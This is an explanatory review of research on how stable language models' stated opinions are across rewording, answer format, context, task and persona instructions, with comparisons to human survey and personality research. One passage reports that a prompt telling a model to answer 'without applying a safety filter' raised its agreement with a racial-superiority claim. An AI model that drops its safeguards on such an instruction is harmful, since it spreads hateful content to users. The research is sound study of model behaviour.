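# Whether language models hold stable opinions, and what that means for their use as social agents

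## What it means for a language model to have an opinion

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants that run on such models, and people sometimes ask them contested questions. A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because their values differ, such as whether abortion should be legal, how many immigrants a country should admit, or whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end their life. The assistants often take a side in their replies. The position a model expresses in such a reply is its stated opinion, a term that leaves open what, if anything, the model believes.

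For several years researchers have given language models questionnaires written for people, including the US General Social Survey and the European Social Survey, as the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) records. The answers are hard to interpret because a model's position may change when the question is reworded, when the model is asked for an essay instead of a multiple-choice answer, when the user argues back, or when the prompt mentions who will read the reply. If the position does change, a headline such as "chatbot favours gun control" mostly reflects how the question was asked. If it doesn't, a popular model brings the same lean to all of its many conversations.

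Some people object to the vocabulary of research on language models' opinions. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a comic dialogue on a statistics blog, Jessica imagines a speaker who tries to present work on the "beliefs" of language models. The audience rejects that word, then "subjective distributions", then "representation", and finally even "states". The speaker's best reply is that human beliefs aren't clear-cut either, since what people report depends on how you ask them and often fails to explain what they do. Researchers can set aside the question of consciousness and still test which changes of circumstance leave a model's position unchanged.

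### How a model produces an answer

In the first stage, pre-training, a developer runs an enormous body of text through a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next in the text. The text includes sermons, court rulings and forum quarrels about euthanasia, and the network gets better at continuing all of them. It makes little sense to ask for the model's opinion at this stage, because a good continuation of a sermon will contradict a good continuation of a libertarian pamphlet.

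Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps as follows. Annotators compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those marks. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A political lean can enter through the text the predictor learned from or through the annotators. Post-training also determines which character the model plays by default.

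After that the weights normally stay as they are while people use the model. What differs from one conversation to the next is the context: everything the model receives before it answers, including the developer's instructions, earlier messages, documents and any stored memory. Given a question and a context, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

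p(answer | question, context) = p(word 1 | question, context) × p(word 2 | question, context, word 1) × …

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt because it picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. This variation is called sampling noise, and a setting called temperature controls how much of it there is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word. This removes the variation, but it also hides how strongly the model favors an answer. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49% will answer "agree" every time, as will a model that gives "agree" 99%.

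A single reply from a language model is one draw from a distribution of possible replies. The word "opinion" is therefore useful here only if it refers to that distribution and to how it shifts when the context changes.

### Telling a view from noise

A model has a fixed view on a question if its lean stays much the same in every context tested. It has a conditional disposition if its lean differs between contexts but is predictable within each. It has no view if its answers don't depend on the proposition's content.

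Suppose researchers want to tell these apart. They put the proposition "assisted dying should be legal" to each of three models 100 times in each of four contexts: a bare survey question, a briefing for a hospital about a particular patient, a school debate, and a letter to a patient's family. They then count how often each model agrees.

| Model | Survey | Hospital briefing | School debate | Family letter | Average | Chi-square |
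|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 91 | 89 | 89.5 | 0.53 |
| B | 95 | 40 | 90 | 35 | 65 | 134 |
| C | 52 | 47 | 50 | 49 | 49.5 | 0.52 |

If context made no difference, a model would agree with the same probability p in every context, but its counts would still vary by chance. In 100 independent draws, the standard deviation of the count is √(100 × p × (1 − p)). For model A, p is about 0.895, so the standard deviation is 3.1. Counts from 84 to 95 would be unremarkable, and A's range only from 88 to 91. For model B, the same formula gives 4.8, but B's counts differ by as much as 60.

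The last column tests whether the counts vary across contexts by more than sampling noise would explain. It is the sum of the four squared differences between each count and the model's average, divided by 100 × p × (1 − p). If sampling noise were the only source of variation, the result would be around 3 and would exceed 7.8 only one time in twenty. Model B's 134 is too large to be explained by sampling noise alone. Model A's 0.53 doesn't prove that context has no effect, because 100 draws per context can't reliably reveal a difference of a few points. The test requires more than one draw per context.

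Models A and C are equally steady, so the chi-square column can't separate them, but they differ in how far their averages are from an even split. Across all 400 answers, chance would move a perfectly undecided model's average by about 2.5 points either way. C's average is half a point from 50, while A's is 39.5 points away. C is stable in the way a coin is, and that kind of stability doesn't amount to a view on assisted dying.

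A count near 50, though, could come from indifference, from considerations that balance, or from something unrelated to the question. For example, a model that always picks the first option will have a count of 50 if researchers put "agree" first half the time. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* cites a 2024 finding that models' answers to political surveys can become statistically random once researchers correct for the position of the options. High counts can mislead too. Model A might agree with nearly anything, which researchers can check by giving it "assisted dying should be illegal" and seeing whether its count falls from 90 to about 10.

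One round of testing shows that context affects model B's answers, but not yet that it does so consistently. B seems to favour legalisation in the abstract and to be less supportive when the question involves a patient. If a second round, with fresh wordings of the same four contexts, again gives roughly 95, 40, 90 and 35, and a fifth context involving a patient also scores low, then B has a conditional disposition. If the second round instead gives 30, 85, 45 and 90, B has no such disposition. In either case, B's average of 65 does not describe its behaviour in any of the four contexts.

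Studies have found models that give consistent answers, at least across small changes in wording. *MillStone* (2025) prompted models on contested issues in six neutral wordings, 15 times each to allow for sampling noise. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, produced responses in favor of keeping the US penny in circulation in every trial, while seven other models' responses were overwhelmingly against it. On 21 issues, nearly all responses from all the models supported the same side. One model declined to take a position more than 30% of the time on 19 issues, and counting only "agree" responses would not distinguish these refusals from disagreement.

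### Changes an opinion might survive

Six neutral wordings are a mild test. The changes that researchers have in mind when they ask whether an opinion is stable include at least these:

- Rewording. The question keeps its meaning and loses its phrasing, or the options change places.
- Answer format. The model writes freely where before it chose from a list or a scale.
- Task. The issue comes up inside other work, such as drafting a news article or choosing between two policies.
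- Argument. Someone offers reasons or evidence against the position, or merely insists.
- Audience. The model has information about who is asking, who will read the answer, or what other participants hold.
- Time. The question returns later in a long conversation, or after the developer has updated the model.

A model that passes an easy test of stability can't be trusted to pass a harder one. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers under changed prompts with their baseline answers, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averages 0.80 over three rewordings but drops to 0.55 when the prompt has it answer as a language model. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scores 0.68 and 0.74 on the same tests, so it is less stable than GPT-5.4 under rewording but more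 stable when answering as a language model.

Each change disturbs a different part of the process. Rewording a question alters the words from which the model computes its probabilities, but a model that responds robustly to the question's meaning will give the same answer. Changing the audience adds new information, and post-training may well have taught the model to respond to it. Ghafouri and colleagues make a parallel point about human annotators. They treat consistency over time, across wordings, across presentation orders and across related items as four separate tests, because each detects a different fault. They add that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all four tests while measuring something other than what the researcher intended.

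Asking a person the same question six months later shows whether the opinion lasted through half a year of news, moods and conversations. If an unchanged model gets an identical prompt six months later, in a fresh conversation, the answer is only another sample. The delayed retest, which matters most in research on people, is therefore very weak evidence that a model's opinion is stable unless something in the context or the weights has changed in between.

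Whether a change in position counts against a model depends on whether the cause is relevant to the question. A model that changes its answer when two options swap places hardly has a position, but it should still be open to argument, because a position that no argument can shift is a dogma.

### How steady people's opinions are

All this assumes some idea of what a real opinion looks like, and the obvious standard is a person's opinion. Political scientists and psychologists have measured how stable people's opinions are and found them less stable than one might expect.

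The classic account is Philip Converse's, from 1964. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Converse's explanation was that a core of the public had settled opinions, while many of the rest had none and politely picked an answer more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. If a share s of people never change sides and everyone else flips a coin, then s + (1 − s)/2 of them will give the same side twice. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so the remaining 70% would be answering at random. Converse found that this two-group model fitted one question almost perfectly, an abstract one about government and private enterprise in fields such as housing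 and electric power, but fitted the others less well.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, agreed that people's survey answers are unstable, but argued that this is because most people have too many opinions on an issue, rather than none. In their data, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer in January and June 1980, compared with about 30% expected by chance. They proposed that a person has conflicting considerations about an issue and answers by averaging whichever ones come to mind, with recent thoughts more likely to do so. Suppose six of someone's ten considerations favour higher public spending. If they answer from the first one that comes to mind, they will favour higher spending 60% of the time. If five come to mind and they go with the majority, this rises to 74%, so thinking more makes their answers steadier even though their considerations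 are the same.

In May, one of Zaller and Feldman's respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. When interviewers asked people to stop and think before answering, roughly three quarters showed some conflict on the issue. The theory also explains why question order matters so much. In a Cold War experiment they describe, 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% would if they had first answered a question about American reporters in Russia. Zaller and Feldman admit that the thoughts people reported correlated with the answers they gave, but that this can't show which produced which.

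Annotators whose judgements go into post-training can be inconsistent too. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person rated the same prompt and reply more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including one in which a friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 looked like judgements formed on the spot. A noncommittal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. These cases show that the training signal on contested questions may be partly noise, but they don't show how common the problem is because they were selected for inconsistency.

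Psychologists had a similar argument about behaviour. In 1968 Walter Mischel reviewed decades of attempts to show that people who are more conscientious than others in one situation, for example, are also more conscientious in the next. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) recalls how badly these attempts had gone. A 1929 study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp found an average correlation of about 0.14. According to Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, the correlations in Mischel's 1968 review reached at most about 0.3 to 0.4. Many readers concluded that personality traits did not exist.

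Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are the wrong thing to correlate. People vary a lot from one occasion to the next, but they may vary around different central points, which can be found by averaging over many occasions. Fleeson tested this in 2001 by having people rate their own behaviour several times a day. Any one person's behaviour varied more between occasions than people's averages differed from one another. Yet people's averages for one week correlated with their averages for another at around 0.9. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, a 2021 study, found weekly averages of trait-related experiences just as steady, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 for neuroticism, extraversion and openness.

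Both sets of numbers can be right, because averaging over situations raises the correlation. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if behavior in single situations correlates at r, then averages over k situations correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.3 and k = 20, this gives 0.90. The low figure is relevant to predicting what a person will do this afternoon, and the high one to choosing a colleague for the next ten years.

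Averaging can hide differences in how someone behaves across situations, as model B illustrates. Mischel gives the example of two people with the same average level of aggression, one of whom bullies subordinates and charms superiors while the other does the reverse. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) used observations of children at a summer camp, about 167 hours per child, to test whether such patterns last. They compared each child's profile across five kinds of situation in two separate sets of occasions. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less so than average when another child made a friendly approach. This child's two profiles correlated at 0.89, while another child's correlated at only 0.49. So people do have dispositions that depend on the situation, and these also vary in how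 stable they are.

Most people would therefore also fail a test that requires a model never to change its answer. A fair comparison makes the same change for both people and models, then measures how far their answers move and what moves them. If a model's answers shift when the order of questions changes, that shift should be compared with the jump from 37% to 73% among people, rather than with perfectly fixed opinions. Even then, the two figures differ because the human one describes many people, some of whom would have given the same answer either way, while the model's describes repeated draws from a single system. One person's wavering may cancel out another's, but a model that leans one way under a certain wording will lean that way for everyone who uses it.

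## Questionnaires and the effect of wording and format

The simplest way to find out which positions a model takes is to give it a questionnaire and score the answers. Much of the early research used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001. It has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two scores between −10 and +10, one for economic left to right and one for libertarian to authoritarian.

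From January 2023, researchers put these propositions to ChatGPT and generally found it on the libertarian left. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had used the test on language models. All 12 had tested some version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and ten had instructed the model to pick one of the four options. Only three had altered the prompt to check whether the result changed. In one of them, GPT-3.5 stayed in the same quadrant when the researchers negated the propositions, but moved much closer to the centre.

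### Taking away the multiple choice

Röttger and colleagues then ran the test themselves on ten models, at a temperature of zero. Without an instruction to choose an option, most models didn't. Zephyr 7B and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked an option for only 75.8% of the propositions. Of the 100 invalid responses the researchers read, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 argued both sides.

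Pressure to pick an option worked only on some models. The two GPT-4 versions gave few or no valid answers, even when they were told that the user would lose their job or that the user's grandmother would die. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to pick an option but stopped complying once the prompt included such consequences. So a forced answer often replaces the neutral or two-sided reply the model would otherwise have given.

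The researchers then tested the effect of wording on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the models that complied most often, using ten near-identical versions of the question that introduces each proposition. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in the test website's 2020 placements. Across the ten wordings, Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23, but both models stayed on the libertarian left under every wording.

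The last experiment replaced the multiple-choice questions with requests for a blog post, an opinion piece or a podcast contribution, but still told the model to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing or disagreeing. The majority answer reversed on 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and on 23 for Mistral. In all 42 cases, the model had agreed under multiple choice and disagreed in free text.

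Because those reversals all went in one direction, the format is a likelier explanation than erratic answering. It may push models towards agreement when they pick from a list, or towards disagreement when they write an essay. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the test's unpublished scoring formula from 372 sets of random answers. They found that 43 propositions count towards the social score, and that agreeing with 31 of these moves the score in the same direction. A model that disagrees more with everything will therefore appear to move along the social axis, which can look like a change of politics. In Röttger and colleagues' data, 84.6% of GPT-3.5's changes on that axis went from authoritarian to libertarian, and the format may explain at least part of this.

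### A more favourable result

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favorable conclusion about models' consistency. They had GPT-4 write questions about topics that are controversial in the United States, China, Germany or Japan, such as euthanasia, and about uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving. The set has about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting every rewording and translation separately. Without the translations, there are 3,793 questions on 180 topics.

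They checked whether answers stayed consistent across rewordings of one question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and free-text formats, and translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They also recruited 165 people to answer the controversial American questions, with 81 answering several rewordings of the same question and 84 answering related questions on the same topic.

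Models with at least 34 billion weights were about as consistent as the people, or more so. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and about 0.46 is the worst possible result with two options, the people averaged 0.29 across related questions and the larger Llama 3 model averaged 0.19. Most models were somewhat less consistent when answering in free text than in multiple choice.

These averages hide large differences between topics. Llama 3's inconsistency score was 0 on women's rights but about 0.4, close to the maximum, on euthanasia. The models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones, more than twice as consistent for Llama 3 but only about 17% more for GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues point out that some inconsistency across related questions is reasonable, because someone can think euthanasia is wrong without wanting it to be illegal.

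### How both studies can be right

The two studies tested different models and used different items. Röttger and colleagues' counts of reversals come from GPT-3.5 and a model with 7 billion weights. Moore and colleagues concentrated on larger models, and noticed that most of the smaller ones they tried favoured options according to their position. Röttger and colleagues' items include "The freer the market, the freer the people", a slogan that a careful respondent might take either way. Moore and colleagues used plain policy questions written by GPT-4, many of them about topics that few people argue over.

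Measured instability also depends on the threshold. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as unstable if any of ten wordings produced a contradictory answer. Suppose each wording independently had a 5% chance of reversing the model's usual answer. The chance that all ten agree would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so roughly 40% of propositions would count as unstable even though 95% of individual answers were the usual one. The study found 23% for Mistral and 37% for GPT-3.5. The strict threshold doesn't explain the reversals between multiple choice and free text, because those were measured by comparing majority answers.

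The biggest difference is in what the researchers measured. At a temperature of zero, Röttger and colleagues saw only each model's most likely answer. For multiple choice, Moore and colleagues used the probabilities that the model gave to the options, and compared them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, this is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

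They found the distribution closest to all of a model's answers, then averaged the answers' distances from it. Their upper limit of 0.46 corresponds to the square root of the divergence, so the last column here uses the square root.

| Chance of agreeing, first wording | Chance of agreeing, second wording | Does the most likely answer reverse? | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | yes | 0.46 |
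| 60% | 40% | yes | 0.07 |
| 95% | 60% | no | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | no | 0 |

If a model's probability of giving one of two answers falls from 60% to 40%, it has contradicted itself by Röttger and colleagues' method but hardly changed by Moore and colleagues'. A fall from 95% to 60% is much larger, but it isn't a contradiction by Röttger and colleagues' method because the most likely answer stays the same. A model that stays evenly split gets a perfect score by Moore and colleagues' method, which may partly explain why they found text predictors more consistent than the assistants built from them. Llama 3 before post-training averaged 0.12, with little difference between topics, as one would expect of a model with only slight leanings.

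The measure also makes models look more consistent relative to people. A person has to say yes or no, so someone who wavers and gives one of each scores the full 0.46, while a model that wavers between 60% and 40% scores 0.07. However, the people who answered several rewordings could remember their earlier answers, which may have made them more consistent. It is hard to know how far these two biases cancel out.

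Debevc and colleagues found the same trade-off in newer models. Lowering the temperature made the models' answers to any given prompt vary less, but it also made them more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Testing at a temperature of zero therefore makes an undecided model look extremely sensitive to wording. Using probabilities also has a drawback. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which reviews earlier work, the probabilities an assistant gives to the listed options often don't match the answer it then writes.

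### Context that has nothing to do with the question

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) tested changes that, unlike rewording, had no apparent connection with the question. They gave GPT-3.5 one standard questionnaire on ten personal values, such as benevolence, tradition and power, and another on six cultural values, such as individualism and indulgence. In one experiment, they put a short conversation about chess, grammar, a poem, history or jokes before the question. In another, they put the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article about a music genre there. In a third, they formatted the question as a chat message, a configuration file, or Python, C++ or LaTeX code. They ran each questionnaire 50 times per context, with the answer options in random order.

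The topic of conversation and the text format each shifted all 16 values by more than chance would explain, and the music paragraphs shifted 13. GPT-3.5 scored higher on indulgence after talking about jokes than after talking about grammar, and lower on benevolence when the question was written as C++ code. Kovač and colleagues found that these shifts were often larger than the changes found in studies of people's values over years of early adulthood. They concluded that a model is less like an individual than like a "superposition of perspectives", from which the context selects one.

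The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Some of the contexts aren't really neutral, because a conversation full of jokes suggests a light-hearted speaker, and little of the C++ code in a model's training text is about kindness. If jokes reliably raise indulgence, GPT-3.5 had a conditional disposition that a researcher can map. The music experiment can't settle this because it used only one paragraph per genre, so it can't separate the effect of jazz from the effect of that particular paragraph. But it shows that the model's score on a bare questionnaire was a poor guide to its score in the middle of a conversation, which is where people encounter the model.

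Answers can also shift when the options stay the same but the question says which one is already in force. In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed that people tend to prefer whichever option is described as the status quo. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated one of their experiments with 24 simulated people, who chose among four ways of dividing a safety budget, with each option presented in turn as the current arrangement. On all five models, the simulated people favoured the current option, although the effect was weaker with GPT-4o. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study with similar results on moral dilemmas. The models tended to favour leaving things as they were, for instance when the question was whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health.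 They also tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that the consistent answer was "yes".

A tendency to favor existing policies should be treated differently from a tendency to favor the word "no". The fact that a policy is in force can be a reason to keep it, since people make plans around it and repealing it takes effort, but the word "no" is not a reason to choose an answer.

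### What newer and larger tests found

GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are long out of date, and more recent results are mixed. GPT-5.4 kept most of its answers when questions were reworded, which is a mild change. *PoliticsBench* (2026) took eight models through four-stage role-play scenarios and scored their replies from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of the eight averaged between 19 and 39. Scores rose by an average of 0.61 points between the first stage and the last, and no model moved by more than 8.5. But Claude's scores, which averaged 25, had a standard deviation of about 13, so individual results varied far more than the overall position changed.

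Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, used a much larger sample, sending about 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They placed the answers on the same ten value dimensions as those of some 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Each model's answers varied, but around a stable centre of its own. For 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those within any national group of people. Since this compares one system with thousands of different people, it is weak evidence on whether a model is steadier than a person, and the stable centre is the more useful finding. In the study's most dramatic example of fluctuation, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often changed their answers over five identical runs, but the task was to predict emojis, so the result has little bearing on contested questions.

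Answer length also matters, at least for small models. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of the values that support each action. In one, Emma must decide whether to reveal her health status, which sets honesty and courage against privacy. Nair and Wang inferred a model's ranking of 301 values from its short answers, with an algorithm that video games use to rate players in team matches. A value's rating rises when the model chooses the action that value supports. They then asked the model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference and inferred a second ranking from how early each value appeared.

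The two rankings correlated only weakly for five families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Rankings from 5 arguments were also a rather poor match for those from 10 or 20, and post-training brought only modest improvement. But choosing between two actions is a different task from listing arguments. A model might open with the argument it can state most clearly, then choose the action that a later argument supports.

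### An unstable lean or an unreliable instrument

A score can change because the model's lean has changed or because the test measures it badly, and poor measurement alone can produce a weak correlation. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, meaning the correlation each would have with a repeat of itself, the observed correlation between them is the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂). With reliabilities of 0.4, two rankings that reflect the same values would correlate at only 0.4. Nair and Wang repeated the long answers, and the model family with the least repeatable rankings, OLMo, also showed a weak correlation between short and long answers. That weak correlation may therefore reflect noise as much as any change in what OLMo favours.

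The Political Compass has faults in its scoring. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the scoring and found that only 18 of the 62 propositions count towards the economic score, and one counts towards neither the economic nor the social score. Switching an economic proposition from one extreme answer to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average. Completely random answers would produce economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points (a variance of 3.91). GPT-3.5's economic score of −1.5 under one of Röttger and colleagues' wordings is well within that range. A model that always picked "strongly disagree", regardless of the proposition, would score 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis.

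To separate such effects from the model's politics, Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They drew 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other features, and they reversed the order of the options and of their labels so that a preference for a position would average out. For a score C and a prompt configuration s, the total variance splits into two parts:

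Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The variation in a model's scores has two parts, the spread of its answers to the same prompt and the shift in its average position from one prompt to another. Changing the language alone often shifted the scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Despite this variation, the larger models fell on the libertarian left on average.

The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre, but this is not evidence of moderate views. Half of its individual answers pointed left on the economic axis and half pointed libertarian on the social one, exactly what chance would give. For Gemma 3 27B, the shares were 71% and 70%, so its lean showed in its individual answers.

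The direction of answers was also more stable than their strength. When the prompt told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, the share of "strongly" answers on economic propositions fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. Much of the change in a Political Compass score can therefore come from how strongly a model agrees or disagrees, even when it stays on the same side.

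Other instructions had far larger effects. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 by default, +6.94 when told to answer as a supporter of laissez-faire, and −7.42 as a Marxist. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 200,000 characters to play and found that the larger models covered more of the compass, up to 49%, compared with 14% to 35% for the smallest. So a model with a clearer default lean can also be easier to shift with an instruction. The instruction needn't mention politics. In free-text tests by Debevc and colleagues, a note telling the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" raised average agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by 1.32 steps on a four-step scale, and with one about astrology by 1.20.

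Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, gave small open models additional training on either political text or neutral text, such as scientific papers. Neutral text changed the scores about as often as political text did. For Llama 3 8B, social scores shifted significantly after all four kinds of neutral training and three of the four political kinds. These models' political leanings may be so loosely fixed that any training shifts them, or the training may have changed how the models use a four-point scale without changing their politics. Either could change the scores, so researchers can't tell from the test which happened.

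Testing models with a second instrument can help show whether a result depends on the questionnaire. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave the same models 67 policy questions from Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates, and a set of questions from actual Swiss referendums. The models looked progressive on the general Smartvote questions and centrist on the concrete referendum proposals. Both instruments may be reliable, in which case they measure different things and a single score for a model's politics would describe neither.

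A model's average political leaning, even when measured well, is a weak guide to its answer on any one issue. Gemma 3 27B leaned left in 71% of its economic answers but still gave a rightward answer to roughly five of the 18 economic propositions. Someone who knew only that the model leans left would guess wrong on those five. To predict its answer on a specific issue such as euthanasia, they would have to ask it about that issue, in several wordings and in the format its users will see.

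## Forced choices and the effect of the task

A scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" combines which side a model takes with how emphatically it answers, which distorted some of the Political Compass results. A forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two options, avoids this problem. It also lets researchers compare very different things, such as a tax cut and a cure for a disease, and estimate from thousands of choices how much a model favours each. The strongest case for stable values in language models comes from this method.

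### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike. The prompt asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B". The researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt and did the same with the options swapped, to cancel out any tendency to pick one letter.

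They then gave every outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. They used a formula based on the work of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s, in which an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with standard deviation σ. The probability that the model picks A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

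where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce the model's choices. Suppose a 10% fall in global poverty has a mean utility of 2.0, a horse 0.3 and a kayak 0.1, each with σ = 1. The model would pick the fall in poverty over the kayak 91% of the time, but the horse over the kayak only 56% of the time.

Any set of choices has some best-fitting utilities, so Mazeika and colleagues checked whether those utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting. Accuracy rose steadily with model size. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Coin flips would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible answer sets are cycles. The largest models produced them in less than 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and the utility they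 gave a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results.

The method also works on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. It predicted 92.1% of choices about policy outcomes, the least predictable of its four subjects. This accuracy does not establish whether the utilities motivate what a model does.

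The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed almost the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options, rephrased the question or put it after a long software log. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared five versions of its prompt on other models and did find some sensitivity to wording and to the order of options.

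Mazeika and colleagues also found order effects. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, which improved predictions for a wide range of models. This is decent evidence for their interpretation, though averaging would also improve predictions if the habit were just a bias unrelated to preference that cancels out.

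The bigger limitation is that the list is so varied that many pairs are as lopsided as the fall in poverty and the kayak. A model can get all of those pairs right and produce almost no cycles, yet have no settled order among outcomes that are close in value.

### The same choice inside different tasks

People rarely ask an assistant which of two states of the world it prefers. They ask it to write something, and it makes choices along the way. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) calls the task in which a model makes a choice the "deployment context", and tests whether the model's preferences stay the same when the task changes. Unlike a software log, a task is relevant to a choice between a life and a sum of money, because it determines who will read the answer and what tone the model should use.

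The study tested five models in five contexts: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four of the contexts, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). The prompt for these named the task, gave the two options, and ended with an instruction to reason within the task before choosing. The fifth context, called neutral, had only the question. The model could write up to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before it answered.

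One experiment compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people, and two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual. The other compared 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems and the model's own survival. Most were close to outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' list. Each model chose between the outcomes in each of 1,225 pairs 20 times in each of five contexts, making 122,500 choices. Each model also made 126,000 choices about countries, bringing the total across all models to about 1.24 million.

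An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o-mini consistently favours the Global North, meaning richer countries such as France, Japan and the United States. Trhlik and colleagues found that the size of this bias depends on the task. On subjective traits, Llama 3.3 70B ranked the seven northern countries an average of 2.7 places above the eight southern ones in the neutral context, but only 0.7 places above them in a vlog script. On factual traits, the gap was 7.5 places in all five contexts, the largest possible, because every northern country ranked above every southern one.

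Control runs on Llama 3.3 70B repeated the country experiment with different wording and at different temperatures, to compare the effect of the task with that of smaller changes. Changing the task produced a statistically significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing the instructions produced one in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), where the temperature result is about what chance alone would give at the usual threshold. Paraphrasing moved a country by 0.36 places on average, while changing the task moved it by 1.03 places on the subjective traits. The task effect also appeared with the new wording, in 31 of 60 comparisons. These controls cover only one model and only the country rankings, so they don't show how much noise there is in the utilities.

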